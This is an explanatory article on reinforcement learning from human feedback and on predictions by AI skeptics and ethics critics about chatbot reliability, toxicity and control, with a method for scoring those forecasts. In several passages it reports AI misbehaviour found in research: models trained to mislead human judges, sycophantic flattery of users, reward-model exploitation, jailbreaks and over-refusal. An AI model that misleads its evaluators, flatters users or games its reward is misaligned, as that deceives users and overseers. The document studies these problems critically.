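# Predictions by AI skeptics and ethics critics that chatbots could not be made reliable, non-toxic or controllable

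## What is training from human feedback, and what was it supposed to fix?

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) is a method for training a chatbot on people's judgments of its answers. People compare answers, and developers train a second model to predict which ones people prefer. They then train the chatbot to produce answers that the second model scores highly. OpenAI made the method famous with ChatGPT, which it released in late 2022. Between 2021 and 2023, several prominent critics predicted that such training would not make language models truthful, inoffensive or controllable.

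### Before the feedback: predicting tokens

A language model handles text in tokens, which are words or fragments of words. Given some text, it computes a probability for each token that could come next. Software picks one of the likelier tokens, adds it to the text and runs the model again on the longer text, until the answer is complete. Models that write this way are called auto-regressive. During training, developers run the model over an enormous number of documents and adjust its parameters so that it gives a higher probability to the token that came next. OpenAI first trained GPT-4 this way on public data, such as internet text, and licensed data, according to the *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023).

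A model that has had only this training is called a base model, and it makes a poor assistant. In *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Lambert (2025) prompted a large base model from Meta with "The president of the united states in 2006 was". The model named George W. Bush, then went on to mention the governor of Florida, a deadline under an internet gambling law and a treaty on plant breeding. Tülu 3, a model with further training, gave only Bush's name and his dates in office.

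The training objective rewards a model for predicting what people wrote, regardless of whether it was true or decent. If people on the web tend to follow a phrase with a slur or a popular myth, then that is the right prediction. In *RealToxicityPrompts*, Gehman, Gururangan and colleagues (2020) examined the web text used to train the early model GPT-2, and an open replica of that text, and found abusive material and many articles from unreliable news sites. They also gave harmless sentence openings to five base models. For about half of the openings, the models produced something toxic at least once in 25 tries.

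Li, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *When Bad Data Leads to Good Models*, found some evidence that a toxic base model need not make a toxic chatbot. They trained small models on clean web text plus a growing share of posts from 4chan, a forum known for abusive posts. The base models became more toxic as the share rose, but up to a point their toxicity also became easier to suppress afterwards, apparently because the models had formed a more distinct internal representation of it. The models had only one billion parameters, and the researchers suppressed toxicity mainly by shifting the models' internal activations as they generated text, which is not RLHF. The result is still a reason not to infer a chatbot's behavior directly from its training data.

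### The procedure, with one prompt and two answers

The best-documented early version of RLHF for a general assistant is InstructGPT, ChatGPT's predecessor. In *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022) wrote that they wanted to fix language models' tendency to make up facts, produce biased or toxic text, and often ignore instructions. They attributed these faults to training models to predict the next token on a web page, which is a different task from following a user's instructions helpfully and safely. They cited, among other works on these faults, a 2021 paper by the linguist Emily Bender and her co-authors, so developers and critics largely agreed about the problems, though they disagreed about the remedy.

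When OpenAI (2022) introduced ChatGPT, it used an example prompt that asked about the time Christopher Columbus came to the US in 2015. InstructGPT's answer treated the visit as real and described an excited Columbus enjoying it. ChatGPT's answer said that Columbus died in 1506, then described what he might have thought of the modern country. Suppose that InstructGPT's answer (A) and ChatGPT's answer (B) both come up as candidates during training.

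Before anyone ranks the model's answers, contractors write good answers to thousands of prompts, and developers train the base model to imitate them. OpenAI used about 13,000 prompts at this stage. The training is still next-token prediction, but on better text, and the resulting model answers questions instead of continuing them.

Next the model produces several answers to each prompt, and a contractor ranks them. For InstructGPT there were four to nine answers at a time. Here the contractor puts B above A. Developers use such rankings to train the reward model, a language model altered so that it puts out a single number, the reward *r*, in place of text. The difference between two rewards stands for the odds that a person would prefer one answer to the other:

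P(B preferred to A) = 1 / (1 + e^−(r_B − r_A))

If A and B have equal rewards, the predicted chance that a rater prefers B is 50 percent. It rises to 73 percent if B's reward is higher by 1, and to 88 percent if it is higher by 2. Training adjusts the rewards so that the responses people ranked higher score higher. The rewards cannot match every ranking because raters disagree. The 40 or so contractors who worked on InstructGPT agreed with one another on about 73 percent of comparisons.

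Then comes the reinforcement learning. The chatbot answers fresh prompts, the reward model scores the answers, and an algorithm makes high-scoring answers more probable. No person needs to read the answers at this stage, which is what makes the method affordable, and also what makes it risky. The reward model is an approximation, and a chatbot under enough pressure to raise its score will drift into odd text that the reward model overrates. To limit this, developers subtract a penalty for drift:

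score = r − β · log(p_now / p_start)

Here p_now is the probability the chatbot currently assigns to the answer, p_start is the probability the demonstration-trained model assigned to it, and β sets the strength of the penalty. If an answer has become ten times as probable as at the start, the penalty is 2.3β.

In the first tests, contractors preferred the largest InstructGPT to the GPT-3 base model 85 percent of the time. On tasks such as summarizing a supplied text, the rate of invented content fell from 41 to 21 percent. Toxicity fell a little, but only when the prompt asked for respectful text, and measured bias did not fall. However, OpenAI had told its raters to prioritize helpfulness during training, and asked them to prioritize truthfulness and harmlessness only in the final evaluation. These early results are therefore weak evidence of what RLHF can do when developers use it to reduce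 harmful output.

### Raters reward what they can see

The procedure does not require anyone to know whether an answer is true. If one digit in answer B were changed so that Columbus died in 1508, the answer would still be polite and fluent, and it would still identify the false premise. A rater who did not look up the date would rank it first, and training would then favor the wrong date along with the politeness.

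OpenAI conceded at ChatGPT's launch that this stage of training had no "source of truth", and that trainers preferred longer answers that looked more comprehensive. It has since argued that standard training and tests also reward guessing over admitting ignorance. On his blog Astral Codex Ten, Scott Alexander described RLHF as aligning a model with whatever makes the raters reward or punish it. He guessed that the raters had instructions to reward answers for being satisfying, true and inoffensive, goals that can conflict.

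*Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024) measured how far human approval can diverge from correctness. People judged output from models before and after RLHF, with three minutes for an answer about a long passage or ten minutes for a computer program. Approval rose by 6 to 14 percentage points after RLHF, while correctness barely changed. In one of the question-answering set-ups, the share of wrong answers that people accepted rose from 41 to 65 percent. The models were small and the judges had little time, so an effect of this size may well not carry over to commercial chatbots, but its direction is what one would expect when human approval is used as a proxy for truth.

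Tone is easier to steer, and training can make it too confident or too hedged. Raters in *Human Feedback is not Gold Standard* (2023) marked fewer errors in assertive answers, though better answers may also just sound more assertive. The reward model in *Relying on the Unreliable* (2024) gave plain statements an average score of 4.03 and hedged ones −1.86. InstructGPT, by contrast, hedged too much. Asked what happens when someone fires a cannonball at a pumpkin, it replied that there was no way to predict the outcome accurately. Ouyang and colleagues suspected that this was partly because they had told raters to reward humility. Such an instruction changes which tone raters reward but doesn't give them facts they lack.

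RLHF can affect the accuracy of a model's answers as well as their manner. OpenAI reported that the GPT-4 base model was only slightly better than GPT-3.5 at resisting common falsehoods, but much better after RLHF. Raters do, however, have a fair chance of recognizing common falsehoods.

### RLHF is one part of post-training

Post-training is everything developers do after text prediction to shape a model's behavior, and Lambert writes that RLHF is now "just one piece" of it. *Transformer-Based Language Models Across Domain Verticals* (2026) describes Constitutional AI, in which the model criticizes and revises its own answers against a list of written principles, and those critiques replace much of the human ranking. For GPT-4, OpenAI similarly had the model itself grade answers against written rubrics. In reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, a program checks the answer to a math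 problem or runs the tests for a piece of code, and the model gets a reward only if the check succeeds. This provides a source of truth, at least where answers can be checked. In adversarial training, people try to get the model to break its rules, and developers train on the results. OpenAI's *GPT-4 System Card* reports that this helped but did not fully solve the problem.

A forecast about RLHF is therefore narrower than a forecast about language models. If chatbots became reliable at arithmetic through checkable rewards, someone who said in 2022 that no language model could do so would be wrong, but someone who said only that human ratings would never make them reliable at it could still be right.

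The two can also disagree about causes, as they do with sycophancy, the tendency to flatter users and agree with them. Many researchers have blamed it on the raters. *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (2026) explains that if raters favor answers that accept a user's premise, the reward model learns to treat agreement as a mark of quality, and optimization then amplifies it. In *Don't Blame The Preferences*, Yang, Zehr and colleagues (2026) tested for the effect in three open models whose developers had published a version from every stage of training. Before preference training, the models' sycophancy scores were already at least 92 percent of what they were afterward. Preference training raised the score in only four of nine comparisons, by 4.2 points on average.

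That seriously weakens the usual explanation, but perhaps doesn't refute it. The models had at most eight billion parameters, and their developers used simpler relatives of RLHF that learn directly from pairs of answers, without a separate reward model to exploit. *From Preference Data to Personalization* (2026) finds that people do prefer somewhat more validating answers on average, but that the preference is often strongest where agreement is appropriate. A critic who predicted that RLHF would make chatbots flatter users would be right that they do, but quite possibly mistaken about much of the cause.

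### Who made the forecasts, and how to score them

Deep-learning skeptics, including the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus and the computer scientist Yann LeCun, think language models lack something essential to intelligence, such as a model of the world or the ability to plan. AI-ethics critics, such as Bender, study the present social harms of AI, including bias, misinformation and exploited labor. Alignment pessimists expect that current training will not stop highly capable AI from pursuing goals its makers did not intend.

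The same scoring rule can serve for all of them:

1. State the claim, as close to the critic's wording as possible.
2. Say whether it is a persistence claim or an impossibility claim. A persistence claim forecasts that a kind of failure will still occur in later models. An impossibility claim forecasts that developers cannot remove the failure, or cannot much reduce it, without a different kind of system.
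3. Name a measure that could refute it. If nobody can name one, the claim gets no score.
4. Report what the measure showed.

The second step matters most, because one kind of claim is much more likely to turn out false than the other. Suppose a postal service misdelivers one letter in a hundred. One observer predicts that letters will still go astray in ten years. Another predicts that the error rate cannot fall much as long as people address envelopes by hand. The service buys better sorting machines, and the rate falls to one in ten thousand, although the handwriting is as bad as ever. The prediction about handwriting was wrong. The prediction that letters would go astray was right, since at a million letters a day a hundred still reach the wrong house, but it would have been right in almost any future that still had mail. Popular chatbots answer many millions of questions a day, so predicting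 that they will still make errors is about as safe.

Some impossibility claims are almost as hard to refute. The claim that a problem "cannot be removed" holds as long as a single case turns up, and no test can establish a rate of exactly zero. After 3,000 trials without a failure, the true rate could still be as high as about one in a thousand, at the usual 95 percent confidence level. Measurement can, however, refute the claim that a problem "cannot be much reduced".

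The clause about a different kind of system also needs care, because a chatbot that looks things up in a search engine is still an auto-regressive language model. If its error rate falls, a skeptic may fairly say that the search engine caused the improvement, so whoever scores the prediction has to record what the developers changed as well as how far the error rate fell.

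## What did the deep-learning skeptics predict?

Gary Marcus and Yann LeCun both held that language models lack an internal model of the world, and that adding data and parameters would not give them one. Marcus mostly predicted from this that the next model would keep failing in familiar ways. LeCun made the much riskier claim that nobody could make an auto-regressive model factual, non-toxic or controllable.

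### Marcus's seven predictions for GPT-4

On Christmas Day 2022, a few weeks after ChatGPT came out, Marcus made seven predictions about OpenAI's next model in *What to Expect When You're Expecting … GPT-4*. He guaranteed that "minds will be blown". But he gathered from rumors that the model's architecture was essentially the same as GPT-3's, and he thought no such system could build internal models of how the world works.

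1. GPT-4 would be "reckless and hard to control", and would make a significant number of stupid errors that nobody could fully predict. This is a persistence claim. A very low error rate on ordinary requests would refute it, as would a dependable way of telling in advance which requests will fail. Marcus gave no figure for "significant".

2. Its reasoning about the physical, psychological and mathematical world would still be unreliable. Marcus expected GPT-4 to solve many individual items from older tests but to trip up on longer and more complex scenarios, and he did not think it could give reliable medical advice. This too is a persistence claim. To refute it, a tester would need new problems that the model could not have met in training, including long ones, and the model would have to do about as well on them as a competent adult. For medical advice the natural comparison is a doctor.

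3. Hallucinations would be common and easy to induce. Guardrails would be either too weak, so that users could get around them with "jailbreaks", or too strong, so that the model refused reasonable requests. Both parts are persistence claims. A low rate of false statements would refute the part about hallucination. The part about guardrails calls for two measurements on the same model, because a model that refuses everything is immune to jailbreaks. Marcus added that bad actors would eventually copy much of GPT-4 and leave the guardrails out, which is a forecast about people more than about the model.

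4. Programmers would not be able to connect its output reliably to other software, such as a database or a virtual assistant. Language Log's *Alexa down, ChatGPT up?* carried a longer version of the argument: a language model produces words, so someone has to build another system to turn the words into actions, and nobody knew how to do that reliably. Marcus's version is a persistence claim and probably the easiest of the seven to test. Engineers can count how often the other program ends up doing what the user asked.

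5. GPT-4 "by itself" would not be an artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning a system that can take on arbitrary tasks. Without external aids it would not beat Cicero, Meta's program for the board game Diplomacy. Nor would it drive a car reliably, or make a robot anything like as versatile as the cartoon housekeeper Rosie. This is a persistence claim with unusually concrete tests, though a text model that could drive a car would probably have astonished Marcus's opponents too.

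6. Alignment between what humans want and what machines do would remain a "critical, unsolved problem". GPT-4 would not reliably keep to shared values of helpfulness, harmlessness and truthfulness, and people would discover concealed bias in it within days or months. This is another persistence claim. The part about bias has a deadline, but a single example is enough to confirm it. Elsewhere, Marcus, in *Hard-forked! Casey Newton’s distorted portrait of Gary Marcus and AI skepticism*, made the weaker claim that "we still really cannot guarantee" that a given system will be honest, harmless or helpful. No finite number of tests could refute that.

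7. Scaling alone would be useful only up to a point. Trustworthy general AI would come from more structured systems, with more built-in knowledge and explicit tools for reasoning and planning. Within a decade, "maybe much less", the field would move from pure scaling to combining language models with other techniques. This is the one impossibility claim on the list. A trustworthy general AI produced by scaling alone would refute it. The forecast about the field would fail if researchers were still relying on pure scaling at the end of 2032.

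The seven predictions are about GPT-4 as a finished product, including whatever post-training OpenAI gave it, rather than about RLHF itself. The first six also depend little on Marcus's theory. They would come true if GPT-4 had these kinds of faults for any reason, whether it lacked a world model or had too little training.

### The same list for GPT-5

In August 2025, shortly before GPT-5 was released, Marcus published the list again. "I was right on the money then," he wrote. He explained at the end that he had replaced "GPT-4" with "GPT-5" and trimmed a few lines. The cuts included the warnings about medical advice and the forecast about bad actors. He also added "agents" to the software that people would struggle to build. It is a pity that he cut the medical warnings, because they were among the few items on the list that would have let a reader compare the model with a human professional.

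Around the start of 2025, Marcus judged that the original seven predictions had "largely held true" for every model released in 2024, though the last was still pending. He also admitted that he had been "flat out wrong about investors", who had kept funding OpenAI at a valuation above $150 billion, and that AI-generated misinformation had so far done less harm than he had feared. A year later, he counted sixteen of his seventeen "high confidence" predictions for 2025 as correct. Some were very safe, such as the prediction that AI would replace less than 10 percent of the workforce within the year.

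In the one outside attempt to score Marcus's claims, *Analysis of Gary Marcus's AI Claims Shows He's More Right Than Wrong*, an analyst who posts as davegoldblatt had Claude and ChatGPT grade 2,218 claims from Marcus's newsletter against the evidence up to March 2026. Marcus was right more often than wrong on the claims that could be checked, and did best when he was specific and technical. But language models did the grading, and a simple tally gives an easy prediction as much weight as a hard one.

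Marcus has not changed his position on general intelligence. In early 2026, Quattrociocchi, Capraro and Marcus argued in *Rumors of AGI's arrival have been greatly exaggerated* that high benchmark scores are not the same as the flexible competence that "AGI" originally meant.

### Alexander's objection

The best-known criticism of Marcus's method predates the list. In January 2020, Marcus published some simple prompts that GPT-2 got wrong. For example, given two trophies on a table and then one more, it put the total at five. In June 2022, Alexander, in *My Bet*, tried nine of these prompts on the newest version of GPT-3, which got between five and seven right, depending on how strict the marking was. He then tried six prompts that the original GPT-3 had failed, and the newer version scored four and a half.

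The model now correctly located clothes that had been left at the dry cleaner's. It earned the half point on a story about a lawyer with stained trousers and a clean bathing suit. In its output, the lawyer still wore the bathing suit to court, but with a note that this would not normally be appropriate. Alexander also tried similar questions of his own to check that OpenAI had not just patched the model to answer the published ones.

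Alexander described a cycle in which a company releases a model, Marcus shows that it fails at a trivial task and blames its lack of real understanding, a bigger model of the same kind succeeds at that task, and Marcus finds a slightly harder one. Alexander argued that none of Marcus's examples had shown that the models were far from true intelligence, though he was careful to say that this did not prove Marcus wrong about the distance.

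In *What does it mean when an AI fails?*, Marcus accepted that newer models were more likely to answer any given question correctly, but he saw "zero qualitative change". He argued that they had absorbed more and longer sequences of words but still had no cognitive model of the world. His frequent co-author, the computer scientist Ernest Davis, pointed out that Alexander had retested only prompts that the older model failed, so he could not have noticed anything that had become worse. When Davis went through his and Marcus's full set of GPT-3 questions, he found fewer wild answers and some old errors corrected, but also some answers that had become worse. He also asked GPT-3 to think step by step about when a cow that died yesterday would be alive again, and it concluded that this would take nine months.

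Marcus then offered to bet that if OpenAI gave him and Davis unrestricted access to GPT-4, and it was basically the same architecture with more data, within a day they would find "lots of examples" of failures in physical, temporal and causal reasoning.

Alexander declined, because he expected them to succeed. He wanted Marcus to name a kind of reasoning problem that GPT models would never be able to solve. If one model could answer 20 percent of all such problems and its successor 40 percent, he saw no reason to rule out a later one that answered them all. He put Marcus's questions to a five-year-old, who got 73 percent right compared with GPT-3's 63 percent, and asked whether she had a world model. He guessed that pattern-matching turns into a world model when there is enough of it, but his confidence was close to 50-50.

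Marcus replied in *Does AI really need a paradigm shift?* He put the chance that AI would need a paradigm shift at 90 percent, compared with the 60 percent implied by Alexander's forecasts. He put the chance that the solution would include symbol manipulation, the explicit handling of propositions and rules, at 80 percent, compared with an implied 34. He also said he would post a video admitting he was wrong if a "GPT-10" that was just a bigger GPT-3 could read whole novels, watch whole films and answer subtle questions about the characters. That test could refute his view, but it is hard to apply because developers seldom change only the size of a model. If GPT-10 also had years of new post-training, both men could cite its success as support for their views.

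They had much the same argument about image generators three years later. In 2022 Alexander had bet a reader that by June 2025 an image generator would get at least three of five intricate scenes right, including a fox wearing lipstick in the arms of an astronaut. Alexander reported in *Now I Really Won That AI Bet* that ChatGPT 4o got all five right. In *Scott Alexander’s Misleading Victory Lap*, Marcus conceded that Alexander had won the bet but disputed his conclusion, because prompts that have been public for years may end up in the training data. He asked the same model for a stage with a one-armed person, a five-legged dog and a three-headed bear, among others, and it failed four times in a row. Alexander had also ended his post with a harder prompt that the model got wrong.

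### How much a reissued prediction can show

Marcus and Alexander agreed on most of the facts. Both expected each new model to fix many of the old failures, and both expected critics to find new ones. The GPT-4 list is therefore weak evidence for Marcus's theory, even if every flaw it said would persist did persist. An observation supports one theory over another only to the extent that the first made it more likely. Suppose Marcus's theory made it certain that GPT-4 would still make stupid errors, and Alexander's made it 95 percent likely. Seeing the errors should move an undecided reader from 50 percent to about 51 percent confidence in Marcus's theory. Seeing them again in GPT-5 would add about the same small amount.

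When Marcus offered the bet, he also allowed that GPT-4 might produce fewer "absolute howlers per attempt", and that breaking it might take three paragraphs instead of one. A steep fall in the error rate would therefore not have counted against him.

*Elon Musk is on a prediction rampage* (Marcus, September 2026) criticized Musk for a similar habit of reissuing forecasts. Musk had guessed in 2024 that AI would be smarter than any single human by around the end of 2025, and he was now making much the same forecast for the end of 2027. The cases differ because Musk's first forecast had already failed when he reissued it, whereas Marcus's had been safe from the start.

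Marcus's forecast was safe, but it was still good advice. He was arguing against what he called "tremendous optimism" about GPT-4, and anyone deciding in 2022 whether to let the next model answer medical questions unsupervised would have done better to listen to him than to the optimists. He deserves credit for that, but giving good advice does not show that he had found the cause of the errors or that they could not become rare.

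Some of his other predictions are more informative because his critics would bet against them. In the 2025 dispute over images, he predicted that clear counterexamples would "still be easy to find at the end of 2027" because of limits inherent in language models. He had just found half a dozen in under an hour, so someone can test the prediction by repeating the search and timing it.

The two sides also disagree, at least nominally, about the predicted shift to more structured systems. When OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra in September 2026, Marcus (2026), in *Hot take on GPT-6 Astra*, called it "extraordinarily vindicating" that the model builds and manipulates symbolic world models. He relied on an analysis by ARC Prize, which tests models in unfamiliar environments that they have to work out for themselves. In those tests, Astra kept compact notes on the state of each environment and what each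 control did.

It is not yet clear whether this vindicates Marcus, because that depends on where the notes came from. In 2022 he had called for "genuinely new architectures" with explicit knowledge and world models at their core. If OpenAI's engineers built such a component into Astra, he was right. If a language model learned to write such notes because training rewarded the results, that is closer to Alexander's view that world models grow out of pattern-matching. Marcus complained that outsiders knew little about how the system worked, and said the key question was how robust the ability is.

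### LeCun's stronger claim

LeCun agreed with Marcus that scale would not be enough, but his forecast was specific to large language models (LLMs) that generate text auto-regressively. On 13 February 2023, when he was chief AI scientist at Meta, he posted that these models make things up and that this "can be mitigated but not fixed by human feedback", the most direct forecast about RLHF that either man made. He expected factual, non-toxic and controllable systems to come, but wrote, "They just won't be auto-regressive LLMs".

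Until then, he recommended existing systems as writing aids and "not much more", and he called combining them with tools such as search engines "highly non trivial". He said they performed better at computer code because the world a program manipulates, unlike the real world, is limited, deterministic and fully observable.

LeCun had hardened his wording by 28 March 2024, when he lectured at Harvard. On one slide of *Objective-Driven AI* (LeCun, 2024), he called auto-regressive models "doomed" and "not controllable", and wrote that they "cannot be made factual, non-toxic, etc." He backed this with a formula in which the chance of a correct answer shrinks exponentially as the answer gets longer, and judged the problem "not fixable (without a major redesign)". On another slide he listed things that such models were not good for, including reasoning, planning, math and using search engines and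 calculators.

He showed the slide again at New York University on 10 September 2025. According to PPC Land, a marketing trade site, the only change to the wording was a condition added to the formula, "assuming independence of errors". That is a large assumption, but he did not soften his conclusion.

The 2023 and 2024 versions need separate scores. "Mitigated but not fixed" is the mildest sort of impossibility claim, because it means only that human feedback won't remove every hallucination. "Cannot be made factual" could mean the same, but the formula implies that long answers will almost always contain an error. A model that regularly wrote long, accurate answers would refute that much stronger claim. The toxicity claim is testable if "non-toxic" means what a customer would mean by it. A very low measured rate of toxic output in an ordinary auto-regressive chatbot would then show that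 LeCun was wrong.

LeCun's own alternative limits what he can plausibly count as "a major redesign," an exception that could otherwise protect almost any claim from being proved wrong. He wants systems that learn how the world works from sensory input such as video, plan by predicting the results of their actions, and obey fixed safety objectives while they plan. They would be controllable "by design, not by fine-tuning." A chatbot that became reliable through more post-training would depend on the fine-tuning he rejected, so it would be strange to count it in his favor. It is less clear how to count a chatbot that became reliable by looking things up.

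LeCun has since left Meta and started a company, AMI Labs, to build the kind of system he describes. His recent public remarks are as scornful as ever, but they are about the limits of what language models can do, and they could all be true even if chatbots rarely made things up and almost never insulted anyone. Fortune (2025) quoted him as saying that "We are not going to get to human-level AI just by scaling LLMs". In April 2026 Brown University (2026) reported his view that an industry backed by hundreds of billions of dollars was counting on language models to reach human-level intelligence, which he called "complete BS". At a conference covered in French Tech Journal's *LeCun at RAISE* (2026), he granted that language models can pass the bar exam and write code but called them "completely useless, essentially" for real-world signals such as video and industrial sensor data.

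## What did the AI-ethics critics predict?

The AI-ethics critics made fewer forecasts than Marcus and LeCun. They mostly described harms that language models were already causing, and asked companies to build and release the models differently. The main exception is Emily Bender, who said in 2023 that hallucination was not fixable.

### From web text to biased models

In *On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots*, Emily Bender, Timnit Gebru and two colleagues asked whether language models were getting too big. Bender teaches at the University of Washington, and Gebru is a computer scientist who studies the social effects of AI. The other two were Angelina McMillan-Major and Margaret Mitchell, who is credited as "Shmargaret Shmitchell". They presented the paper in March 2021, about a year before OpenAI described InstructGPT, and their main example was GPT-3, a base model.

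Bender and colleagues argued that training data drawn from billions of web pages still doesn't represent everybody's views, because every stage of collection favors people who already dominate public discussion. Younger people and people in rich countries are more likely to be online. Harassment then makes some sites unwelcoming. Twitter, for example, suspended some people who had received death threats and left the senders' accounts open. Developers also choose which sites to draw on. OpenAI gathered GPT-2's training text by following links from Reddit, and in a 2016 survey 67 percent of Reddit's American users were men and 64 percent were aged 18 to 29. Software that follows links is also less likely to find blogs that few people link to, such as those on which some older people write about age discrimination.

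Filtering can make the imbalance worse. The makers of one large data set threw out every page that contained any of about 400 "bad words", most of them related to sex. This may have removed pornography and some hate speech, but it also removed pages on which gay men use words such as "twink" about themselves. For GPT-3, OpenAI kept the pages that most resembled pages that Reddit users had linked to, and nobody measured what else this discarded.

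Bender and colleagues concluded that white supremacist, misogynistic and ageist views are more common in the training data than among the public. Their evidence doesn't fully support this, because they inferred what the text contains from figures on who writes online. But they had good support for the weaker claim that web text is full of prejudice and that models learn it. For example, an earlier study had found that Google's model BERT associated phrases about disabled people with more negative words.

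They also expected any filter for slurs to miss much of this prejudice, because it contains no taboo words. Someone who writes "woman doctor" implies that doctors are normally men, and someone who calls a woman's account of sexism a "tantrum" implies that she is being childish. This was an early statement of the difference between toxicity and subtler bias, which later mattered a great deal for measuring the effects of RLHF.

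### What a toxicity score leaves out

Bender and colleagues also distrusted automatic classifiers, the obvious way to test a model's output for abuse. Researchers had found that Perspective API, a widely used classifier, gave higher toxicity scores to sentences that mentioned marginalized groups or particular names. Auditors also have to decide in advance which groups to check, and most had started from the categories in American anti-discrimination law, which may be the wrong ones elsewhere. People also disagree about what is offensive. Men and women, for instance, differ significantly in what they regard as sexual harassment online, so any automatic rule will contradict some people's judgments.

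These objections are reasonable, but they don't all imply the same error. A classifier that reacts to any mention of a minority will overstate the toxicity of harmless text, while one that misses condescension will understate the harm. If a chatbot's toxicity score fell steeply and human readers agreed that it had become less abusive, the improvement would be hard to dismiss as an artifact of the classifier. But the lower score would be little evidence of whether the chatbot still relied on stereotypes, such as assuming that doctors are men.

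### Words without meaning

The paper's title comes from its account of what language models do. People guess at each other's beliefs and intentions when they talk, and at a writer's when they read. Bender and colleagues argued that a language model has no intentions to guess at. Its training data contains the forms of words without the meanings that speakers attach to them. The model therefore strings together forms that tend to occur together, "without any reference to meaning", and the reader supplies the meaning. In a later interview, getAbstract's *If It Sounds Like Sci-Fi, It Probably Is*, Bender explained that "parrot" is used as a verb meaning to repeat without understanding, and that "stochastic" means random but following a probability distribution.

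Bender and colleagues argued that fluent machine-generated text is hazardous because readers assume that a person meant it and is accountable for it. They cited a Palestinian man whom Israeli police arrested after Facebook's software translated his post, which said "good morning" in Arabic, as "attack them" in Hebrew. They worried that such errors would be even harder to notice in longer passages of fluent machine translation.

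Marcus and LeCun also think that language models lack a model of the world, but they concluded that someone should invent a better kind of system. Bender and colleagues were more concerned with who is accountable for the output. In a footnote, they considered systems that steer a language model toward a chosen style or topic, which is roughly what post-training does. They denied that steering gives a system something to communicate, and suggested asking instead whether the system, or the organization that deploys it, is accountable for the truth of the text. A company could largely meet that standard by accepting legal liability, without changing the model. Bender recommended this to getAbstract, saying that OpenAI should be accountable if ChatGPT produces something that amounts to libel or medical malpractice.

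### What the paper forecast

Bender told UW News, her university's news service, that the paper was the first exhaustive review of the literature on the risks of such models. Much of it therefore covers harms that other researchers had already documented.

Its clearest forecast is that language models "will reproduce and even amplify the biases in their input". This can be tested by comparing a model's output with its training text. Suppose that 70 percent of the doctors in the training text are men. If 85 percent of the doctors in the model's own stories are men, it has amplified the bias, and if 70 percent are, it has reproduced it. If 50 percent are, the forecast was wrong for that model and that bias. The forecast was fairly safe for base models but is riskier for chatbots that have been through post-training, which the paper hardly discusses. Bender and colleagues did allow that fine-tuning,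 meaning further training on a smaller set of examples, might update a model's outdated social attitudes if someone chose the examples carefully.

They came closest to claiming impossibility when they quoted an earlier paper by Abeba Birhane and Vinay Prabhu, which said it is a fantasy to feed AI systems the world's beauty, ugliness and cruelty and expect them to reflect only the beauty. If that applies to finished chatbots, Li and colleagues' experiment with 4chan posts is some evidence against it, because models trained on more abusive text were, up to a point, easier to make polite.

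Other passages are warnings that extremists could use a model to fill a recruitment forum with imaginary sympathizers, and that biased output could end up in the training data of the next model. Neither warning has a probability or date, so neither can be scored. The recommendations can't be scored either, because they aren't predictions. They include collecting only as much data as a team can afford to document, imagining how a project might fail before starting it, and exploring ways to watermark synthetic text so that people can detect it.

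### The first reactions to ChatGPT's guardrails

OpenAI released ChatGPT with a filter that declined many inappropriate requests. On 6 December 2022, within days of the release, the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor wrote in *ChatGPT is a bullshit generator* that racist, sexist and biased output was still a problem for all generative models. They said the filter worked well enough to feel like a big improvement on earlier tools, but there was "still a long way to go". These remarks describe the product at the time and don't predict how it would develop.

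They were harsher about accuracy. When they asked ChatGPT basic questions about information security, most of the answers sounded plausible but were wrong. They thought it was useful mainly for tasks where users could check the answer (such as debugging), where truth didn't matter (such as fiction), or where the training data contained a source of truth (such as translation, because the data included translated web pages). Yet they called the accuracy problem "not necessarily hopeless", because a language model asked to judge its own answers had done far better than chance. They expected models to improve but suspected that mistakes would become harder to spot, even for experts, because the models were getting more convincing just as fast.

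Their least successful judgment was about demand. They thought it "far from obvious" that people would soon use chatbots in everyday life for learning, search or conversation, and people soon did. But they had tied this doubt to accuracy, and thought chatbots would have limited legitimate uses unless their accuracy improved.

Three days later, *ChatGPT, Galactica, and the Progress Trap* (Birhane and Raji, 2022), an article for Wired, collected dangerous failures. Galactica, Meta's model for scientific writing, had produced a "scientific paper" on the benefits of eating crushed glass. ChatGPT had described how crushed porcelain in breast milk could support a baby's digestion. Google's search engine, which used BERT, had answered a query about seizures with advice to hold the person down and put something in their mouth, both of which are things not to do. Birhane and Raji connected this with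 an older finding that language models ignore negation. One model had completed every sentence of the form "a robin is" correctly and every one of the form "a robin is not" incorrectly, because it gave the same answers to both. Bender, describing what seems to be the same case to getAbstract, had a simpler explanation, which was that the search engine had copied a list from a hospital system's web page without the part that said these were things not to do.

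Birhane and Raji argued that such failures resulted from the builders' choices, and that it would have been "entirely feasible" to choose differently. This is almost the opposite of claiming that the failures could not be fixed. Better guardrails are not evidence against them, since they were asking for better products. They noted that negation was one of the few linguistic skills that had not improved with size, but this described models up to 2022, and they did not predict that the failures would last. They did object when OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, responded to racist and misogynist text from ChatGPT by asking users to help improve it. They regarded this as unpaid work that would fall mostly on the people the text insulted.

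Gebru co-wrote the 2021 forecast about bias, which was not about ChatGPT's filter, so she has no separate forecast about guardrails to score.

About a year after ChatGPT's release, Narayanan and Kapoor returned to the subject with the philosopher Seth Lazar in *Model alignment protects against accidental harms, not intentional ones*. They recalled that prompting GPT-3 with "Two Muslims walked into a" had been enough to produce offensive stereotypes. They argued that this tendency, more than any lack of ability, had kept companies from offering such models to the public, and that RLHF had "very substantially solved this problem". ChatGPT could still produce abuse, but a user now had to trick it into doing so, and they thought it silly to blame the developer for that.

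This judgment, coming from critics of the industry, contradicts any blanket claim that human feedback could not make chatbots inoffensive. Their evidence was mostly commercial, however. Millions of people were willing to use ChatGPT, which suggests that they seldom met open abuse, but not that it treated everyone equally. The critics also acknowledged that RLHF was hard to get right and that some chatbots trained with it were still harmful. They called it "pointless" against an attacker who could write code or had even a small budget, because the attacker could take a freely available model and train the restraint out of it. They left open whether better methods would remove these limits.

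### "This isn't fixable"

Bender was much more definite about hallucination. An Associated Press report of 1 August 2023, O'Brien's *Tech experts are starting to doubt that ChatGPT and A.I. ‘hallucinations’ will …*, quoted her saying, "This isn't fixable." She called the problem "inherent in the mismatch between the technology and the proposed use cases". Estimating likely words is useful for checking spelling or smoothing a transcript, but companies were offering language models as a source of answers. In her view, the models can only ever make things up, and if their text turns out to be correct, "that is by chance".

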